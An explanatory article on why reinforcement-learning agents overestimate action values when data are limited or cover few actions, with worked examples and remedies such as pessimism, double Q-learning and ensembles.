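# Regularisation against overconfident value estimates in reinforcement learning with limited data

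## How a reinforcement-learning agent estimates value from data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time. A program called the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, along with a new situation. Its designers want a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. Reinforcement learning has produced strong game-playing programs and robot controllers, and developers now also use it to fine-tune large language models.

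Most reinforcement-learning methods depend on value estimates, which are predictions of the total reward that will follow from a situation or an action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the data are few or unrepresentative, some estimates will be far too high, and the agent tends to act on those. Regularisation here means any change to the estimate or the objective that accepts some bias to reduce sensitivity to chance features of the data.

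### States, actions and discounting

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. Take a factory machine that is good, worn or broken; these are its states. Every hour the operator chooses between two actions, running it and servicing it. Running a machine that works earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the present state and action:

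| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 1 | Good 0.8, worn 0.2 |
| Good | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn 0.5, broken 0.5 |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Broken | Either | 0 | Broken |

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the machine's present state and the action taken, not on its earlier history. A policy assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. For example, "run it when good, service it when worn" and "always run it" are both policies.

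Since the process has no fixed end, later rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes an hour later and as 0.35 if it comes ten hours later. A machine that earned 1 every hour forever would have a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the effective horizon. It gives the time scale over which rewards matter, but it is not a sharp cutoff. In this example, rewards after the first ten hours still make up about a third of the total. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

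The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state, or Q-value, is the same expected total when the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The Q-values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

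Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of choosing the best actions from the next state onward.

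Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again. Starting from zero, the machine gives:

| Q-value | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 1 | 1.90 | 2.63 | 8.47 |
| Good, service | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 7.63 |
| Worn, run | 1 | 1.45 | 1.65 | 4.43 |
| Worn, service | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 7.63 |

The first sweep gives only the immediate rewards. In the second, running a good machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.90, and running a worn one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.45, since a broken machine contributes nothing. After two sweeps, running still looks better than servicing in both states. In the third, servicing the worn machine becomes the better choice, at 0.9 × 1.90 = 1.71 against 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.45 = 1.65 for running it. Three sweeps look three steps ahead, which is how long the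 benefit of a repair takes to outweigh the lost hour.

Chen and colleagues show that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. About 43 sweeps are therefore enough to bring every estimate in the table within 0.1 of its limit.

### Counting transitions, or doing without a model

The planner was given the transition probabilities, so it did not have to learn them. Suppose instead that the agent knows the rewards but otherwise has only a log of 62 hours of operation. In 50 of those hours the operators ran a good machine, which stayed good 40 times and became worn 10 times. They serviced a worn machine 10 times, and it always came back good. They ran a worn machine twice, and it kept going both times. If the true chance of a breakdown were one half, two runs without a breakdown would still happen one time in four. The operators never serviced a good machine, and no breakdown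 occurred.

A model-based agent counts the transitions in the log, treats their frequencies as probabilities, and plans in the resulting model. Planning as if the estimated model were the true one is called certainty equivalence. For the good machine, the logged frequencies happen to match the true probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. But in the log, a worn machine stayed worn every time it was run, so the model gives that outcome a probability of 1. In that model, running a worn machine earns 1 every hour forever, so the agent values a worn machine at 10 and never services it. This policy actually obtains 1.82 from a worn machine, while the best policy would obtain 7.63. Estimating a value above the return that the policy obtains, here 10 instead of 1.82, is called overestimation.

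Chen and colleagues estimate how many records would prevent this in the convenient case where a simulator can return any number of transitions for any state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, the number needed for each state-action pair grows with the cube of the effective horizon and the inverse square of the tolerated loss. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 at the same tolerated loss therefore multiplies the requirement by about a thousand. The agent does not need an accurate model. To evaluate one given policy, a number of records roughly proportional to the number of states can be enough, even though the policy's transition table has one entry for every ordered pair of states.

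Model-free methods skip the transition table and adjust the Q-values directly. The best known is Q-learning. After each transition, the agent moves its old estimate a small way, set by a learning rate η, toward a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · old Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Suppose the current estimates for a worn machine are 1.45 for running and 0.90 for servicing, and η is 0.1. The agent runs the machine, earns 1, and finds it still worn. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.45 = 2.31, and the estimate for running rises from 1.45 to 1.54.

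The target contains 1.45, which is itself an estimate. Computing one value estimate from others is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors from one estimate to another. In the log above, the frequencies for a good machine were exactly right, but the planner also values a good machine at 10 because a good machine eventually becomes a worn one. Always running the machine, starting from the good state, actually yields 4.74. Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, traced much of the instability of Q-learning on fixed data to targets that rely on actions outside the data, with errors that accumulate from one update to the next.

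Fitted Q-iteration applies the same idea to a whole dataset. The agent computes a target for every record, fits a new set of Q-values to all the targets together, and repeats. If each state-action pair has its own entry in a table, the best fit is the average target for that pair, which is exactly what value iteration computes in the counted model. So on the 62-hour log fitted Q-iteration also gives 10, and the problem remains even without a model. Plain Q-learning, if anything, needs more data. The bound that Chen and colleagues give for it contains the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the cube, and a lower bound shows that the fourth power is unavoidable for Q-learning with two or more actions. They connect the need for extra data with overestimation.

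A table is impractical when the state is, say, a set of temperature and vibration readings that never quite repeats. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, called the critic, which takes a state and an action and outputs a value estimate. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the target. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration as two extremes of one method. Q-learning adjusts the network once per transition, while fitted Q-iteration trains it until it converges. Most deep methods fall in between, reusing stored transitions and computing the targets from an older copy of the network. In an actor-critic method, a second network represents the policy, and the target uses the value of the action that policy would take instead of the maximum value over all actions.

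The critic adds generalisation, because adjusting its parameters for one record also shifts its output for similar states and actions, including those with no record. This makes large problems tractable, but the critic also outputs a value for servicing a good machine, which nobody in the log ever did, without indicating that the value is a guess. The classical proofs that Q-learning converges do not cover methods that use such a critic, although Levine and colleagues cite evidence that large networks tend to converge in practice.

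### Learning online and learning from a fixed dataset

An online agent collects its own data, so it can correct its overestimates. If it overrates running a worn machine, it will run one, the machine will soon break, and the agent will lower its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment until someone deploys the finished policy. Until then, it gets no new data that could correct an overestimate. The policy, or mixture of policies, that collected the dataset is called the behaviour policy.

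This distinction is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy methods. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so in principle it can run unchanged on a fixed dataset, but in practice this often fails. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained this way can fail catastrophically, and notes that most offline methods therefore add regularisation or constraints. A safe alternative is to imitate the behaviour policy, but the agent then usually does no better than that policy. In the machine example, copying the operators exactly, including running a worn machine two times in twelve, obtains 7.70 starting from a good machine, compared with 8.47 for the best policy and 4.74 for the certainty-equivalent plan. To improve on the operators, the agent has to judge actions they seldom took, and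 Levine and colleagues treat these "what if" questions as central to the offline problem.

How well an agent can estimate a policy's value from data depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that the policy would visit. Chen and colleagues measure coverage for the best policy with a ratio. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of discounted time that the policy spends there by the share of the data that falls there, then take the largest result. The best possible ratio is 1. Starting from a good machine, the best policy spends 85% of its discounted time running a good machine and 15% servicing a worn one. The corresponding shares of the log are 81% and 16%, so the ratio is 1.05, which is nearly perfect. The policy of always running the machine spends 53% of its discounted time in the broken state, for which the log has no records.

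The log covered the best policy very well, but the planner still chose a different one that the log did not cover at all. Uniform data on every state and action would help, but *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this is often unrealistic, because nobody can change past data, and unnecessary when the goal is a single good policy. The harder task is to keep the planner from choosing policies that look good only because there is little data on them.

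That requires some account of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more of them. It differs from the randomness of the machine itself. A worn machine breaks half the time, and no log, however long, will make a particular hour predictable. A long enough log can show whether the breakdown chance is one half or one in fifty, but two hours without a breakdown are far too few. Even if the chance were 0.78, two such hours in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Fifty such hours in a row would be about equally likely if the chance were 0.06. Running a worn machine is the better choice only if the chance is below about 0.035, so even fifty hours without a breakdown would not quite be enough to justify it. An agent that uses certainty equivalence ignores this uncertainty and plans with a breakdown chance of zero.

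### Bias, variance and a coin

A coin tossed three times illustrates the standard statistical remedy. The natural estimate of its chance of heads is the fraction of tosses that land heads. This estimate has no bias, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but it has a large variance. A fair coin lands heads all three times with probability 1/8, and the estimate is then 1. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before taking the fraction pulls every estimate toward one half, so three heads give 4/5. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias whenever the coin is not fair.

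The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so the imaginary tosses help when they reduce the variance by more than they add in squared bias. For a fair coin, they cut the error from 0.083 to 0.030. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, they raise it from 0.030 to 0.036. The biased estimate is better when the probability of heads is between about 0.12 and 0.88. After three hundred tosses, the choice hardly matters. This bias-variance trade-off shows the main difficulty with any regulariser, which is that how much it helps depends on how little data there are and how far the truth lies from the assumption.

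Two broad families of regularisation apply to value estimates. The first shrinks estimated probabilities toward a uniform prior, a starting assumption that all next states, or all actions, are equally likely, which is then corrected using the data. For the worn machine, this would give some probability to a breakdown even though the log contains none. The second, pessimism, chooses the policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value, which is lower where there are fewer data. This is often a lower confidence bound, an estimate minus a margin, set so that the true value lies above it with high probability. Running a worn machine, which has only two records, would get a wider margin than servicing one, which has ten.

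## Why too little data makes value estimates too high

An agent that acts on the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to overestimate the value of its choice, even if each estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is usually highest partly because its error is positive. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) blamed this effect, now called maximisation bias, for failures of Q-learning with neural networks and calculated its size in a simple case.

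Suppose that n actions have the same true value, and that each estimate carries an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Write each error as −ε + 2εU, with U uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of the n values of U lies below a number y only if all of them do, which happens with probability yⁿ. The largest U therefore averages n/(n + 1), and the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

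−ε + 2ε · n/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The excess is a third of ε for two actions, 0.6ε for four, and 0.82ε for ten. Every error averages zero, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the maximum. More data shrink ε, but slowly, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of records. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times as many records per action.

The excess is largest when all actions have the same true value. If the best action's true value exceeds every other by more than 2ε, its estimate is always the highest and the excess is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected nearly the full excess in robot navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and almost none in games, where few moves are good. They also noted that the errors of a real function approximator are generally not independent, which makes the size of the excess hard to predict.

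The same effect occurs outside reinforcement learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and the firm picks the one with the highest estimate. If three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average overestimate shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart, but less quickly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, replacing a figure of 0.22 that came from a simulation error. The firm overestimates its chosen project by this much on average even though it picks the best one 73% of the time.

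### The 1,000-arm bandit

The number of records behind each estimate matters as much as the number of estimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit, a decision problem with a single state. The bandit has 1,000 actions, or arms, and each gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with 99% probability, and each of the other 999 does so with 1% probability. The dataset contains 10,000 pulls of the good arm and one pull of each bad arm.

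An agent that picks the arm with the highest average payout will almost never pick the good one. The good arm will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 pulls, so its average will be slightly below 1. About ten of the 999 bad arms will have paid out on their only pull, which gives each of them an average of exactly 1. The chance that no bad arm paid out is about 4 in 100,000. The agent will therefore almost always expect a payout of 1 from an arm that pays 0.01 on average.

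A second pull of each bad arm would help, because an arm would then have to give a reward both times to look perfect, and the chance that any of the 999 does so is only about 10%. Another million pulls of the good arm would not help. An agent that ranks arms by a lower confidence bound would choose correctly from the original data, because the bound for an arm pulled only once is very low.

Buckman and colleagues concede that the example may look contrived, but argue that a whole policy in a problem with many states resembles an arm. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million deterministic policies, and a log collected by a few similar policies contains little information about most of them. The analogy is loose because these policies are all evaluated from the same 40 state-action estimates, so their errors are far from independent. But the agent still searches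 a very large set of policies and has good data on few of them.

### Why overestimation costs more than underestimation

The bandit agent estimated the good arm almost perfectly and still lost nearly everything. Buckman and colleagues explain such cases with a bound on the loss. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π from the starting state and V̂(π) its estimated value. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one the agent chooses because it has the highest estimate. Then

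V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ min over π of [ (V(π*) − V(π)) + (V(π) − V̂(π)) ] + max over π of [ V̂(π) − V(π) ]

The bound holds because the agent chose the policy with the highest estimated value, so V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π) for every policy π. The loss is therefore at most V(π*) − V̂(π) plus V̂(π̂) − V(π̂). The second difference is how much the agent overestimates its chosen policy, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate for any policy. Since the inequality holds for every π, it also holds for the π that minimises V(π*) − V̂(π).

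Underestimation affects only the minimum, which is small if at least one good policy has an estimate that is not much too low. Underestimating a bad policy therefore does no harm, and underestimating a good one does little harm if another good one is available. Overestimation affects the maximum, which is small only if the agent overestimates no policy by much. In the bandit, the good arm keeps the minimum at about zero, but a lucky bad arm contributes 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 to the maximum, close to the actual loss of 0.98.

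The machine example gives the same result. The log had enough data to value the best policy correctly, so the whole loss of 3.73 came from overestimating the policy of always running the machine.

The bound describes the worst case, and many problems are less severe. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks usually come close to it, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is little data on most policies. A search over all policies will then probably find one whose value is overestimated, and that policy will probably be bad. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't include a measurement of how common such tasks are.

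### How bootstrapping spreads the error

In a bandit, an overestimate affects one choice. With many states, bootstrapping means that overestimating one state's value also raises the estimates of every state that leads to it. Suppose every state has four equally good actions and each update adds a maximisation bias of 0.6ε. Each update also passes on the existing excess, e, and discounts both by γ, so the excess converges to the value that satisfies e = γ(e + 0.6ε). This is 5.4ε for γ = 0.9 and about 59ε for γ = 0.99.

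This bias can reverse the order of states as well as inflate their values. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task with a single reward of 1 at a goal. Discounting should make values fall with distance from the goal, so that the agent reaches it by moving toward higher values. If the bias adds more at each step than discounting removes, states farther from the goal get higher estimates. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this happens once γ exceeds about 0.94. In their simulated navigation task, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest setting they tried. One of their networks often produced values 10 or more above the correct ones, although no correct value could exceed 1.

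Kumar and colleagues give the general rule as a recursion, in which the error of an estimate after an update is at most the new fitting error plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. They illustrate it with a small grid where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, while the behaviour policy usually went to the bottom right. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the parts of the grid with few records to the parts with many, much as the error about the worn machine spread to the good one.

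### Actions that the data do not contain

A neural critic assigns a value to every action, including actions that never appear in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that critics assign to unfamiliar state-action pairs. The paper gives three causes. First, the data may contain nothing similar to the action. Second, the data may contain too few transitions to estimate the real probabilities well, as with the two runs of the worn machine. Third, relevant records may exist but be rare. Training weights each record equally, so the critic fits the common cases at the expense of the rare ones.

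Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but it leads to overestimation because taking the maximum in the target tends to select actions with positive errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, treats this as the older maximisation problem, made harder because the selected action may lie outside the dataset. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and recommends computing targets from actions with lower uncertainty.

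Fujimoto and colleagues tested how serious the problem was on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an actor-critic agent, using a method called DDPG, on three kinds of fixed data:

- a million steps from another DDPG agent's training, with heavy random noise in its actions to make the data diverse;
- the growing record of an agent in training, from which both agents learned at the same time;
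- a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When the two agents learned side by side from identical records, the gap appeared in every trial. The offline agent also failed to learn the task from expert data. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates climbed rapidly. An expert's log, like the bandit's 10,000 pulls of the good arm, contains ample evidence that good actions work but almost none that other actions don't.

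More data would cure ordinary overfitting, but it does not always correct value estimates that are too high. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on increasing amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Adding samples did not close the gap between the negative returns and the very large, positive value estimates. "Too little data" must therefore mean too little data about the actions the agent might choose, which can be true of even a very large dataset.

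### The tandem experiments

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) examined the side-by-side result in more detail. Its design is based on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision. In the paper's version, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns as usual. A passive agent with the same architecture trains on the same batches in the same order, but never chooses the actions. At the start, the two networks differ only in their random initial weights.

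Across 57 games the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and agreed less for the rest. Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the set-up to find the cause:

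| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Compute its targets entirely from the active agent's networks | No overestimation relative to the active agent, but it still fails in all but the easiest games |
| Make the active agent take more random actions | Does better relative to the active agent |
| Add randomness to the game instead of the actions | No substantial change |
| Let it draw on a larger store of past records | Falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
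| Train it more on the same records | Does worse |
| Replace 10–20% of its data with its own experience | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Replace half of its data with its own experience | Gap disappears |

In the targets experiment, however, removing the passive agent's own bootstrapping removed its inflated values but left most of its failure in place. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping worsens the problem but does not cause it, and that the failure comes mainly from missing data combined with a network that generalises wrongly. Strong overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games.

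A "forked" version of the experiment supports them. The passive agent begins as an exact copy of a trained agent, which then stops learning but continues to supply data. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed. The researchers then removed the maximum from training and had the copy predict the returns of the policy that produced the data. Its predictions were accurate on those data, but it did just as badly when it acted on its highest estimates. Selection still matters in that case because the agent picks the maximum when it acts, and slightly high estimates for a few rarely tried actions are enough to make it choose badly.

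A little self-generated experience helps the passive agent, which fits this explanation because the experience lets it correct its overestimates as an online agent does. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the tandem design to agents that learn a model of their environment, and also describes interaction as a way for agents to correct their own errors.

### Recognising the error in practice

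The most direct sign of overestimation is a predicted return far above the return that the policy achieves. If the policy can be run, one can compare the critic's estimate for the starting states with the average discounted return over several trials. Without trials, one can still check for impossible values. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, no value can exceed 10, so a critic that predicts more is certainly wrong. This check misses many errors that stay within the limit, such as the machine planner's estimate of exactly 10.

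Value estimates can also be compared with the logged returns, though this is a weaker check. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) did this for several offline algorithms, using data from a robot that plays games with people. The logged episodes had an average discounted return of −1.36, and all the algorithms tended to predict higher values. Neural fitted Q-iteration overestimated the most, with very high and widely scattered estimates, while an algorithm designed to keep estimates low came closest to the logged average. The check is weaker because the logged returns come from the behaviour policy, and a better policy should have a higher value. A small excess could therefore reflect either a real improvement or overestimation, but a huge one is a clear sign of overestimation.

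Value estimates that keep rising during training are another warning sign. In the Atari games with strong overestimation, the overestimation grew as training continued. Estimates also rise when an agent really improves, so a rise is informative mainly when scores do not rise too. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested agents on Atari data collected by a single behaviour policy. The algorithms with the highest scores also had stable value estimates, though most of the agents did worse than the behaviour policy.

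Scores may also peak early and then collapse, as they did for the copied agents in the forked experiments. Someone who can test the policy only once, at the end, will miss the peak. The training error gives little warning of this, because it measures how well the critic fits its targets on the recorded actions. It can be small even when the targets are inflated or the estimates for unrecorded actions are badly wrong.

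### What double Q-learning removes

The standard remedy for maximisation bias is to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed learning the two sets from different experiences. If their errors are independent, an action overestimated in the first set is no more likely to be overestimated in the second. With n equally good actions and errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε, the average overestimate falls from ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) to zero. When the actions are not equally good, the method can underestimate. For example, if the true values are 1 and 0 and the first set picks the wrong action one time in five, the second set's value for the chosen action averages 0.8, below the true maximum of 1.

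Using two estimators relies on their errors being independent, which is harder to achieve when data are few. Suppose the two runs of the worn machine are divided between two estimators. Each then has data from one run without a breakdown, so both estimate that a worn machine never breaks when run and give a value of 10. The second estimate repeats the error of the first. Two neural critics trained on the same records have a similar problem, since they have the same gaps to fill and may fill them in similar ways. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, usually takes the value from an older copy of the same network, which makes the errors even less independent.

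The agents in the tandem experiments already used Double DQN, and they still failed when training used no maximum, so correcting the maximum cannot be a full solution. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), double Q-learning, older network copies and large datasets reduce offline overestimation only slightly. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that overestimation remains even online in TD3, an actor-critic method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. They are proposing a competing method, but their claim agrees with the earlier experiments.

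Double Q-learning does not directly measure how few records support an estimate. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested countering overestimation by biasing the function approximator toward low values wherever data points are sparse.

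## When the training situations differ from those met later

An agent can estimate values accurately in every situation it trained on and still fail in new ones. This problem is separate from a shortage of data about particular actions, because the agent may have tried every action many times but only in a sample of the environments it will face.

Researchers describe the setting as a contextual Markov decision process, a family of related environments with the same actions. Each episode has a randomly drawn context, such as the layout of a video-game level, that stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent trains on a limited set of contexts and is then tested on new ones from the same distribution, with no further learning. The generalisation gap is the average training score minus the average test score.

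### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure this gap. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels, so there is no limit to their number. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network and by a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN:

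| Training levels | Small, training | Small, new levels | Deeper, training | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network did no better than the small one, but increasing the number of training levels to 4,000 raised its score on new levels by 29 points, compared with 12 for the small network. Randomly generated mazes were harder. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with about 128,000 training mazes.

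*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

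An agent that acts at random has no gap between its scores on training levels and new levels, so a small gap does not necessarily mean that an agent generalises well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In the game Heist, agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on new levels, statistically indistinguishable from the random score of 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to about twice the random score there, but did not improve the score on new levels. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its training runs were short by Procgen standards.

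### What standard regularisers do to the gap

Cobbe and colleagues tested several regularisers on agents with 500 CoinRun levels and the deeper network:

- weight decay, which penalises large network weights;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- data augmentation, which here covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours;
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

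All four methods improved generalisation, though dropout helped less than weight decay. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the three address similar causes of poor generalisation.

Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The comparison is not entirely fair because these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others, though the dropout agents trained for just as long.

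Randomness might help by making the policy rely less on actions that turn out to be wrong on new levels, or by exposing the agent to more varied situations during training. Later work has examined both explanations.

### Guessing a label with repeated tries

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate the danger of commitment with a task in which the agent guesses the label of a pictured item of clothing. A correct guess ends the episode without penalty. A wrong guess brings a penalty of 1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. On the training pictures, the agent can learn to name every item on the first guess, so it has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake.

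Now suppose that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1, given everything the agent could have learned. The expected number of wrong guesses depends on the policy:

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8.0 |
| Guess at random | 2.0 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt" once, then at random | 1.2 |
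| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

If the agent had only one try, "shirt" would be the best guess. With repeated tries, always guessing "shirt" gives four times as many wrong answers on average as guessing at random, because 40% of the time the agent repeats the same wrong answer 20 times.

If an agent cannot remember its earlier guesses and guesses a label with fixed probability π, it makes on average 1/π − 1 wrong guesses when that label is correct. Weighting each label by its probability p gives an expected total of (Σ p/π) − 1 wrong guesses. This is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of p, which here means guessing "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. Guessing each label with its own probability p gives 3 − 1 = 2 wrong guesses, the same as guessing uniformly.

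Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent to label pictures, using 10,000 examples. On new pictures, it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and an agent that ruled out labels it had already tried. All three did equally well on the training pictures. If a critic treats the label "shirt" as certain, it predicts a penalty of zero where the policy's expected penalty is 8. It therefore also overestimates the policy's value, even though every estimate was correct in training.

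### The epistemic POMDP

In the clothing task, the picture determines the label, but an agent with limited training cannot always work out the label from the picture, so in practice the label is hidden. A decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues call it an "epistemic POMDP" when part of the state is hidden by the agent's own lack of knowledge.

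Formally, the agent starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it with the training data D. Each test episode is then equivalent to drawing one environment M from the resulting distribution, without telling the agent which, and keeping it fixed until the episode ends. If the prior is right, the expected test return of a policy π is

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D)

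where J_M(π) is the policy's return in environment M. The best policy generally needs memory, because the results of earlier actions contain information about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to be random.

Planning for the most likely environment can lead to very poor decisions. Suppose the best action in 95% of the possible environments earns 1 per step there but loses 30 per step in the rest. It loses 0.55 per step on average, so an action that earns nothing would be better.

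The same averaging would have corrected the error about the worn machine. If every breakdown probability was considered equally likely before seeing the log, then after two runs without a breakdown, always running a worn machine is worth 4.1 on average, compared with 7.63 for servicing it. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats offline learning from data with limited coverage as an epistemic POMDP, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the same idea to offer an alternative to explicit pessimism.

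Keshari tested the effect of determinism directly by running the same trained Procgen policies in two ways, either sampling actions from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most probable action. In the game Miner, the sampling version scored 5.93 on new levels and the deterministic version 0.60, below the 1.17 of purely random play. A plausible reason is that the deterministic agent repeats a failing route, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In Fruitbot, however, the deterministic version did better, scoring 25.8 against 22.9.

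Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is also not enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching path. For example, an agent might make ten left-or-right choices to reach a goal that is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, returning to the start if it arrives at the wrong place. The best policy without memory chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If each of the nine later choices has a 10% chance of being wrong, the success rate falls to 19%. An entropy bonus can therefore do harm where the best action is already clear.

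### An ensemble that is random where its members disagree

Ghosh and colleagues designed a method called LEEP to add randomness only where the agent is uncertain. It trains four policies, each on a sample of the training levels drawn with replacement. The four samples stand in for draws from the distribution over possible environments. LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1.

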